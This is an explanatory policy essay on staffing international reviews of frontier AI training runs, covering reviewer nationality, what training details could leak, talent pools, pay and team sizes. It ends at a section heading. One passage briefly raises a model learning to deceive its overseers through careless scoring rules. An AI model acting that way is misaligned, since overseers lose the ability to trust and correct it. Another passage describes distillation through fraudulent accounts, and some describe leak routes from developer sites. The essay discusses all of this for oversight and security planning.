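# Staffing international frontier AI reviews: neutral states or the leading AI powers

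## What would an international review team see, and why does a reviewer's nationality matter?

Under the proposed international review of frontier AI, developers could train the most capable AI models only with the approval of a body run jointly by many states. The body would send out review teams to decide whether a training run may start or continue. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and so do many of the people able to judge how such models are made. Whoever staffs the teams therefore has to weigh reviewers' competence against the need for secrecy.

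Suppose a developer in California applies to start a training run. The body needs a reviewer who has trained models at that scale and knows how such runs go wrong. The best-qualified person on its list is a Chinese citizen who has led similar work at a Chinese laboratory. If she joins the team, she will see details that the developer hides from its competitors and that the US government would not want the Chinese government to have. If the body leaves her out, it sends someone less able to tell a sound plan from a flawed one, and its approval is less reliable. A Chinese developer would face the same difficulty with an American expert. Either expert would be a rival reviewer, meaning a national of one leading AI power who examines a developer based in the other.

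### What a reviewer would have to examine

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions or more. The weights start close to random. The developer feeds in text, code and images, cut into small units called tokens, and has the model predict what comes next. The developer then measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Tens of thousands of chips repeat this step for weeks or months. In a later phase, the model attempts tasks, software or human raters score the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. The developer saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during the run.

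What a reviewer needs to see depends on what the review body wants to know. The easiest thing to check is the size of a training run. For the most common type of model, the main phase of training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. (For each token, each weight accounts for roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction and four when the developer works out the correction.) With one trillion weights in use and 50 trillion tokens, the total is about 3 × 10^26. A reviewer could compare that figure with the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run to see whether the declared plan fits the hardware. But developers often keep N and D secret, so even this check can reveal confidential information. A reviewer who counted only chips and hours would avoid that problem but wouldn't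 know what the chips had computed.

Size is a poor guide to danger. To estimate what the finished model will be able to do, a reviewer would want to see the small experiments the developer extrapolated from, what the training data contains, the tasks planned for the later phase of training and the previous model's test results. To judge whether the model might learn to deceive its overseers, the reviewer would have to study how the developer scores the model's attempts at those tasks, since a careless scoring rule can reward the wrong behaviour.

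The evidence available to the team also depends on when the review takes place. Before a training run starts, there is no model to test, so the team has only plans and past results. Once the run is under way, the team could test checkpoints, which are better evidence. But by then the developer has spent much of the money, and there is a working model that someone could steal.

### What a visitor could copy and what a visitor could remember

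Training details are anything a reviewer might see of a training run: code, data, methods, settings, experiment logs, intermediate models and weights. The table ranks them roughly by how much a rival developer would gain from seeing them, with the most sensitive at the top. It also includes basic facts about hardware.

| Training detail | What a rival would gain | How it could leave the site |
|---|---|---|
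| Weights, including checkpoints | A working model without the cost of training it | Only as a copy; one trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes |
| Methods | More capability from the same chips, in later models too | In memory |
| Settings, such as the model's shape and the pace of weight changes | Trial runs it no longer has to pay for | In memory; the important ones may fit on a page |
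| Experiment logs, including failures | Knowledge of which ideas to drop | The full logs as a copy, the conclusions in memory |
| Code | Ready-made software for training | As a copy, though a reader can remember the ideas in it |
| Data | Costly collections of text and tasks | As a copy; sources and filtering rules in memory |
| Number of chips and length of the run | A rough idea of scale and budget | In memory |

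The order is a judgement and would change with circumstances. Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear, but a good method carries over to later models. A rival short of chips may care most about methods that save computation.

The right-hand column matters more for staffing. A host can guard against copying with ordinary measures, such as keeping reviewers' devices out of the building, letting them work only on machines with no outside connection, and searching them when they leave. Reviewers can question a model on such a machine without holding its weights. But these measures can't stop a reviewer from remembering that a certain technique failed at large scale, or that an unusual setting cured an instability. The host can rely only on the reviewer's promise not to share what they learned.

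Expertise makes this worse, because the reviewers best able to assess the Californian developer's run are also the ones who could learn the most from it. Much of what people know about training models is tacit knowledge, which they gain by doing the work and which documents do not fully convey. A reviewer without that knowledge may miss a flaw in a plan, while a reviewer who has it can spot the one surprising number on a page of routine ones and guess why the developer chose it.

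The case for choosing reviewers by nationality therefore rests mainly on keeping methods, settings and failed experiments secret. Locks and network controls provide most of the protection for weights, code and data, whoever the reviewer is. The one exception is that a reviewer who learns how a site protects its weights could help others steal them later.

### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

A reviewer's nationality gives the host some information about motives it cannot observe, because governments have leverage over their own citizens. A state can offer money, a job or research funds to someone who brings home useful knowledge. It can apply pressure through a citizen's relatives or property, or by delaying a new passport. It can also impose legal duties. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. US law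 imposes no duty that broad, but US courts can order American nationals abroad to testify or hand over documents.

A leak is also harder to punish between the United States and China. The two countries have no extradition treaty, and China does not extradite its own citizens. A reviewer from the rival country who had gone home would be beyond the reach of courts in the developer's country.

Governments already consider nationality when they control access to technology. When a firm in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign national, the Commerce Department treats the disclosure as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, even if no file crosses a border.

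Besides leaking information, a reviewer from a rival country could delay a competitor's run by asking for one more test, or refuse approval on thin grounds, while a reviewer from the developer's own country could be too lenient. Even when the reviewer is fair, the losing side may not believe it. Nationality therefore also matters because a body whose decisions cost companies billions of dollars needs reviewers whose verdicts both governments will accept.

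Nationality is a crude measure of risk, though. American agencies do not even agree on how to classify people with ties to several countries. The Commerce Department looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department, whose rules cover military technology, counts every citizenship a person has ever held. China does not recognise dual nationality, and its citizens lose their Chinese citizenship if they settle abroad and become citizens of another country. An engineer who left Beijing and became Canadian is not a rival reviewer on paper, yet her parents may still live in Beijing. Conversely, a Chinese citizen who has spent fifteen years in Californian laboratories would count as a rival reviewer there, although American employers already trust many people like him with the details at issue.

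A nationality test does not detect loyalty to an employer. A reviewer from a small neutral country may have worked for a competing developer, own shares in it or hope to get a job there. That competitor may be based in the same city as the developer under review.

Selecting reviewers by nationality therefore excludes honest experts and admits neutral citizens who have been bribed. It can also do wider harm. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after critics argued that it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent. Nationality is probably most useful when considered alongside residence, family, career and finances. Governments may still insist on it as a firm rule because it is the only one of these factors they can check quickly and defend in public.

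### Four ways to staff a team

The body in the Californian case could send reviewers from neutral states only. A neutral state is one that both leading AI powers accept as belonging to neither side. Engineers from third countries would do the work instead of the Chinese expert or any American. This closes the most obvious route for information to reach a rival government, but qualified reviewers would be harder to find because the rule excludes the two countries with the most experience of frontier runs.

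The opposite approach is party-on-party inspection, in which the states bound by an agreement send their own inspectors to each other. Chinese reviewers would examine the run in California, Americans would examine runs in China, and each side would accept the exposure in return for equal access. At least one draft treaty on AI relies on American and Chinese inspectors. Reciprocity is less reassuring to the side that is ahead, because that side reveals more than it learns.

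Inspectors in an institutional inspectorate work for an international organisation rather than a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, works this way and has staff of many nationalities. The Chinese expert could join such an inspectorate as an employee and depend on the organisation for her salary and career. This would change her incentives, but not where her family lives or what her home government may demand of her.

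A mixed team with divided access would include reviewers from rival states but show them less. The Chinese expert might draw up the questions and interpret summary results, while colleagues from a neutral state read the code and settings. The review would still use her judgement, but nobody knows how well she could judge a run from summaries. Such a team depends on managed access, meaning agreed limits on what inspectors may see, touch, record and take away at a site. The options can also overlap, since an institutional inspectorate could divide access among its own staff.

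### Where the United States and China stand in December 2026

As of December 2026, no international body licenses frontier training runs. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel assesses evidence and has no power over developers. The two leading AI powers have been in dialogue for a few months.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during economic consultations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted on September 24 in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That same week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two official texts, both included in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The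 White House used "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council used "AI" and wrote "in November 2026".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account of the American agenda on November 10. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, to keep human judgement in command of the technology and to alert each other promptly to serious incidents. Pre-release testing is closest to a review team's work, but exchanging practices would not give either side access to the other's laboratories. China's public summary did not list pre-release testing, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)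 pointed out. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident. EconoTimes also cited Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

US President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for lasting human control over it, as Xiong reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the broadcaster NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result came a day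 later, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By November 28 neither side had explained how that would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Gilad Abiri's November 24 opinion essay in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026; roughly, "What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next"), still described the next round as due that month. Press coverage of the summit mentions no separate session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may regard the summit as the promised exchange. Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a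 system, which would bring the talks closer to the subject of review.

Licensing is much further off. On the day of the summit, Trump said of super intelligence, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", BigGo Finance reported. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne, that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A review team with access to training details would need both governments to offer far more than they have so far. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

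## Where are the people who can judge a frontier training run?

If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to let reviewers in, the review body would still have to find qualified people. Observers usually assume that most of them are American or Chinese, but whether that is right depends on whether one counts people by origin, citizenship or place of work. A graduate of a Beijing university who works for Google in California and holds a Canadian passport could be counted under China, the United States or Canada. Rules on who may join a review team would depend largely on citizenship, which none of the main studies of AI talent measures.

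### What the conference counts show

The newest figures come from The Economist, which took a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. It traced where the papers' almost 4,000 authors had studied and where they worked. Like MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, it treated the country of a first degree as a rough sign of origin. For comparison, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, gives figures for 675 authors from the 2019 conference. In the table, "elsewhere" is the remainder.

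| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 11% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 32% |
| Work elsewhere | 30% | 31% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 51% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 12% |
| First degree from elsewhere | 51% | 37% |

More authors now work in China than in the United States, while the share working elsewhere has barely changed. In 2025 most authors worked in one of these two countries, and most had earned their first degree in one of them, although only about one in eight had earned it at an American university.

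American institutions depend heavily on people from abroad. In 2025, about 35% of their NeurIPS authors had a first degree from China, about the same share had one from the United States, and roughly 30% had one from a third country. The third-country share was 42% in 2019 and, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), 25% in 2022.

Many of the Chinese-born researchers have stayed for years. Of the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions, 87 were still at American institutions when Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025. Ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three were in other countries. Among those 87 people, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The study does not record how many had become American citizens, which would decide which country counted them as a rival's reviewers.

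Chinese laboratories rely much more on people trained at home. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised competitors in January 2025, held a foreign degree. Therefore, probably few engineers from third countries have worked inside a Chinese frontier developer.

The Economist also ranked countries by their number of leading researchers, apparently counting one lead author per paper. The ranking covers about 5,760 people, of whom 2,152 worked in China and 1,810 in the United States. About 1,800 worked elsewhere, including 244 in South Korea, 230 in Britain, 210 in Germany, 157 in Singapore, 140 in Canada, 129 in Switzerland and 103 in France. Five of those seven countries are American treaty allies, so China may not regard them as neutral. The other two, Singapore and Switzerland, had 286 researchers between them.

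A looser definition of talent gives much larger numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, uses data from the firm Zeki, which identifies people by their papers, data collections and models. The data cover 21 countries, excluding China, and include 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025 and about 303,000 in the other twenty countries. India comes second with 50,460, but it had only 28 people in The Economist's ranking. Switzerland had 9,980, with 129 in the ranking. Healthcare and image processing are among the most common specialities in Zeki's data, and an expert on medical scans would contribute little to a review of a frontier run.

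### Why published research is a weak guide

Even the narrow count measures a different skill from the one a reviewer needs. A conference paper shows that its authors had a new idea and tested it, usually on a fairly small model. Reviewing a frontier run requires judging things that are seldom published, such as whether a trend seen in small experiments will hold in a model a thousand times larger, or whether a sudden jump in the error is harmless. During 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, mostly because of hardware faults. Engineers learn which problems are routine by working through a run like that, and a reviewer without that experience may raise the alarm over an ordinary restart.

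The conference counts probably also overstate China's share of people with frontier experience and understate the American share. Academic promotion in China often depends on papers at top conferences, as The Economist pointed out, while leading American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that keep their results secret.

The number of notable models each country produces is a better guide to where people have the skill a reviewer needs. Stanford HAI counted 95 such models from 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea five, while Britain, Canada and France had one each. Companies working alone produced 87 and universities working alone produced one. Of the twenty organisations that Stanford HAI lists as the main contributors, only South Korea's LG AI Research is from outside the United States and China.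 OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42 of the models. Developers released 80 of the 95 without training code, so studying most of the models will not show an outsider how they were made.

"Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". Perhaps a dozen organisations have completed a run that was among the largest of its time, and almost all of them are American or Chinese companies. The assumption about where the experts are is therefore well founded if it refers to where they work, but much weaker if it refers to their citizenship, because the American companies employ people from many countries.

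### The pool outside the two powers

The UK AI Security Institute has the world's largest government technical team focused on AI safety and security, according to its job notice *Director AISI*. The institute, founded in 2023 to study and test advanced models, had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to the same notice. A notice from March, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, published under the institute's former name, the AI Safety Institute, put the total at around 250. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

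Britain's AI Security Institute has had leaders who previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its technical staff include people from other industry laboratories, so some of its staff know frontier development firsthand. But testing a model before release is a different job from judging a plan for a training run, and a good tester may never have planned one. The staff are also not all British. The institute offers technical posts to almost all nationalities and sponsors visas, according to its *Careers* page, so a neutral-only rule could exclude some of its own experts.

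The institute's testers also depend on others for access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri reported, but it has no legal power to demand it. Reviewers from third states would find it hard to keep their skills current if either leading power could shut them out of its newest models.

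University groups have strong researchers but much smaller computers. In 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that run took about 6 × 10^24 operations. The trillion-weight run described earlier would take nearly fifty times as many. Still, the Swiss team has handled a large run from start to finish, which few academics have done. According to AI World, Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence also stands out at NeurIPS among institutions outside the two powers. Canada, France and Singapore have many able researchers, as the conference counts show, but their universities do not train models at frontier scale.

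The most useful candidates are probably citizens of third countries who work, or used to work, at frontier developers. None of the studies above counts them, so any figure is a guess. OpenAI credited 483 people on GPT-5, including marketing, design and leadership staff. If six American developers each have 300 people who have worked closely on large runs, that makes 1,800. If 30% come from third countries, as at American institutions generally, that is 540. If a third of those have since become American citizens, 360 remain. Former employees and staff at companies such as LG in South Korea and Mistral in France would bring the total to perhaps 400, though it could easily be half or twice that.

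Nearly all of these people learned this work at American companies. A Chinese developer might well question the neutrality of a Dutch engineer who has spent five years at Anthropic. A rule excluding citizens of America's allies would shrink the group sharply but keep its many Indians. In 2019, 11% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from India, the same share as from Europe.

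### Pay and length of service

Inspectors earn far less than the engineers a review body would want to hire. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers in frontier AI development may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Arms control bodies have usually recruited from fields where private employers offered fewer alternatives.

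Britain has shown that a government can hire some of these people anyway. Its AI Security Institute pays less than private companies but still attracts strong technical staff, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute needed special hiring rules to do so. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that candidates in this field expect to start work about a week after applying. The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, therefore let the institute fill a limited number of posts without open competition, provided that it interviewed candidates thoroughly and reported the appointments. The institute also adds a "technical talent allowance" to basic pay.

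Apart from money, an international review body would have less to offer researchers than the British institute, which gives them early access to models, plenty of computing power and chances to publish. The body's reviewers would get the access but could publish almost nothing, and they might have to promise not to join a developer for a year or two afterwards. The body could, however, pay more. Thirty specialists at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, which is small beside the cost of the runs they would review, and developers could cover it through fees. Persuading member states to accept salaries far above the normal scales of international organisations may be harder than finding the money.

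Limits on length of service add to the problem. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that this already drives expertise away. An inspectorate with that limit must replace about one-seventh of its staff every year, even if nobody leaves early. British appointments can be shorter. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), a list of posts filled under exceptions, shows a 24-month approval for the institute's head of testing.

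Long service has its own drawback in this field, because technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an engineer who left a developer seven years ago would be at least three cycles behind. Terms of three or four years, with steady recruitment from developers, might keep the teams' knowledge more current. But each departure would also put another person who knows several developers' methods back on the job market.

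### How many reviewers would the body need?

The number of reviewers the body needs is the total days of review work per year divided by the days each reviewer has for reviews. Suppose the body examines 40 runs a year with six reviewers each, and each reviewer spends 40 working days on a run, reading the plan, visiting the site, checking progress midway and writing up the findings. That comes to 9,600 reviewer-days a year. If each reviewer has 160 days a year for reviews after leave, travel and training, the body needs 60 full-time reviewers.

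Suppose also that half of each team must have first-hand experience of frontier training, and the other half covers security, hardware and model testing. All these inputs are assumptions, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| | Light regime | Middle case | Heavy regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per year | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Reviewers per run | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Days per reviewer per run | 20 | 40 | 60 |
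| Reviewer-days per year | 1,200 | 9,600 | 48,000 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 8 | 60 | 300 |
| Of these, with frontier experience | 4 | 30 | 150 |

Sixty reviewers would be fewer than the OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors. Finding the 30 with frontier experience would be difficult, because the body would have to recruit about one in thirteen of the estimated 400 candidates from third states, most of whom could earn several times as much elsewhere. That looks hard but possible with good pay. The heavy regime would need more than a third of the candidates, which is not realistic. The light regime could manage with four.

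Real demand would be higher than the figures in the table. A large part of the pool comes from a handful of companies, and a body that took conflicts of interest seriously would bar a former OpenAI engineer from reviewing OpenAI's runs and perhaps those of its closest competitors. Developers may also start runs at about the same time, such as when a new generation of chips arrives. Turnover would add to demand because thirty specialist posts need about four new people a year under a seven-year cap, and 15 a year if appointments last two years.

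### Could training and AI tools enlarge the pool?

Some of the work needs no experience of frontier training. Checking that a data centre ran the computation its owner declared is mainly a job for hardware and security specialists. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed how to verify future AI treaties. It says the field needs network engineers, cryptographers, chip designers and specialists in high-frequency trading hardware, among others. Many countries have people with these skills, but few of those people work on treaties. Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money, and says that China has essentially no community working on AI treaty verification. Britain may help to fill the gap. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)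 promised support for AI verification in October, with details to follow.

Experience of frontier runs takes longer to build, because courses cannot teach most of it. Trainees could practise by training mid-sized models on public supercomputers, as the Swiss group did. They would learn to diagnose failures and extrapolate from small experiments, but they would not encounter problems that appear only at fifty times the scale. Placements at frontier developers would expose them to those problems, but trainees would then see the same secrets as reviewers, and earlier. Even a modest programme could matter. If 20 people a year finished it and half of them joined the review body, they would fill the 30 specialist posts in the middle case in three years.

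AI tools could more quickly reduce the number of reviewers needed. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did, find what deserves a closer look and check their reading against the transcript. A similar tool could flag departures from normal practice in the developer's code and months of experiment logs. If that halved the time per review, the middle case would need 30 reviewers, 15 of them with frontier experience. A capable model could also explain to less experienced reviewers why a setting is unusual, which would let the body hire from a wider group.

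The most capable models, though, come from the companies under review and their competitors. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to let an American company's model read its logs, and reviewers could not safely rely on a developer's own model to assess its successor. They could run a model with published weights on an isolated machine at the site, so that nothing it read would reach the company that made it. That model would probably be weaker than the best private ones, and a host might suspect that a rival's engineers had built hidden flaws into it. The team would still need a few people with enough experience to notice when the model missed something.

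## How much could a reviewer from a rival state give away?

Developers already face a similar risk when they let private evaluators test their models. After consulting 39 experts, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, listed seven risks of such access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Most of the seven concern what an evaluator does on a computer. A reviewer from a rival state would also remember what they learned, and the host has much less control over that.

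### Four routes out of the building

Copying the model is the easiest kind of leak to prevent. A model with one trillion weights fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transmit it in under five hours, but isolated machines, searches and a log of every file opened would stop most attempts. These safeguards would work less well against a reviewer who has an accomplice on the developer's staff or who writes a few numbers on a scrap of paper.

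The host can reduce how much reviewers remember about its methods, but it cannot prevent them from remembering anything. It can limit reading time, inspect notes and show reviewers only what their questions require. Nobody will memorise ten thousand lines of code, but a valuable idea can be very short. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that developers should train on roughly 20 tokens per weight. GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, had used fewer than two. Someone who had seen that ratio in a settings file before publication could have passed it on in one sentence. Devices that check a run without showing anyone its contents would avoid the problem, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or still need testing.

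Failed research directions are even harder to protect. Frontier developers spend most of their research computing budgets on experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a minority of it on the final training runs of released models. A rival that knows which experiments failed can skip them, and the host would probably never find out, because skipping an experiment leaves no trace. The host could withhold records of failures unrelated to the planned run, but reviewers need the relevant ones because past failures are good evidence of how the next run might go wrong.

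A reviewer could also notice details that would help someone break in, such as who administers the storage system, which software is out of date or how guards check badges. Holding the review in a separate building, on dedicated machines, would hide most of this. The host can also close the reviewers' accounts and change procedures after they leave. But reviewers could still remember the names and habits of the staff they met, which would help someone write a convincing fraudulent email. These risks deserve attention even if reviewers see such details only briefly, because a later intrusion could reach the model weights. Reviewers from neutral states pose some of the same risk, since a spy service could break into their email or laptops without their knowledge.

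### What a remembered method is worth

Researchers often measure progress in methods by how much less computation a developer needs each year to get the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guesses that efficiency improves fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the improvement at about threefold a year. The third estimate is based on the price of running open models rather than the cost of training them, so the three agree less closely than they seem to.

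If training methods improve threefold a year, one month of progress is equivalent to about 10% more computing power. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Seven months of progress is equivalent to about 1.9 times as much computing power (3^(7/12)). A Chinese developer that learned every American method at once could therefore train as if it had nearly twice as many chips, but a single reviewer would bring home only some of those methods.

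Followers may gain faster than this. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that once a model reaches a given capability, the computation needed to match it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Over seven months that would be a factor of 5 to 11. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which made it easy for later models to improve on them. The objection is persuasive for secret methods, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

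Chips matter more than methods at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training computation explains 80–90% of the differences in performance among frontier models. Below the frontier, developers' own techniques and methods shared across the industry matter more. A reviewer cannot take chips home, and the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity against China's 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. Even a gain of 1.9 times would leave much of that gap.

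The value behind these averages is spread unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Chinchilla finding accounts for most of the rest. Both advances were published, the transformer by Google researchers in 2017. If a developer discovered something as important today and kept it secret, a reviewer who understood it could quickly give away more than most reviewers could in a career. Estimates based on typical progress are of little use in that case.

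The same study found that the largest gains depend on scale. The better methods developed from 2012 to 2023 might cut the computation needed by a factor of only 20 for very small models, while the transformer alone cuts it by a factor of about 350 at the scale of 2023 models. A rival with few chips could therefore make less use of some secrets. This would protect an American developer more against a small laboratory than against Alibaba or Moonshot, which train very large models.

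These figures are all uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI warns that changing some assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If so, what a reviewer remembers is less useful to a rival, because nobody can memorise trillions of tokens. A reviewer could still easily remember a good rule for filtering them.

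Rivals can also reproduce a method quickly once they know it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and disclosed little about its training. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which achieved comparable results, with a paper describing its method. DeepSeek had probably started work before o1 appeared. A well-placed reviewer at OpenAI might have saved DeepSeek a few months at most.

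### What leaks without any reviewers

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets ended in a much lighter sentence than the original charges suggested. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019. Three years later, while a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him, he began taking what became thousands of pages about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. According to the indictment, he pasted text into a notes app, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

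In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding's lawyers had said the files were personal notes to help him remember his work, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone, according to The Wire China. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer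 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case is weak evidence of how common theft is, because undetected thefts aren't counted. It does show that theft is much easier for an employee than for a reviewer. Ding had years of daily access and a connected computer. Rules against connected devices would have blocked the method prosecutors described.

Most know-how probably leaves legally, with people who change jobs. California law voids agreements not to work for a competitor, so an engineer can move straight from one laboratory to another. She may not take documents or use trade secrets, but she will remember which experiments failed. Some senior people have gone to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. Such moves seem fairly rare.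 Of the 100 Chinese-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, ten had moved from American to Chinese institutions within six years. But each of these people takes home years of experience, compared with perhaps 40 days for a reviewer.

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House made a broader accusation in April. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in September. The agencies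 said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

China rejects the charges. A foreign ministry spokesman called the April claims "entirely baseless" (AFP, *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'*, 2026). In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that Washington had no actual evidence and was ignoring how soon Chinese models appeared after American ones, which it treated as a sign of independent work (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The day after the September advisory, the ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, said that American companies' own reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a monopoly (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson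 responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate when developers apply it to their own models, but objects to fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. There is also independent evidence that Chinese developers use American models in this way. Reuters, in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Such documents probably cannot show how many accounts were fraudulent or what officials knew.

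Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities from examples of how the finished model behaves. A reviewer could also reveal what those examples don't show, including how the developer trained the model and what went wrong along the way.

### Why only the added leak counts

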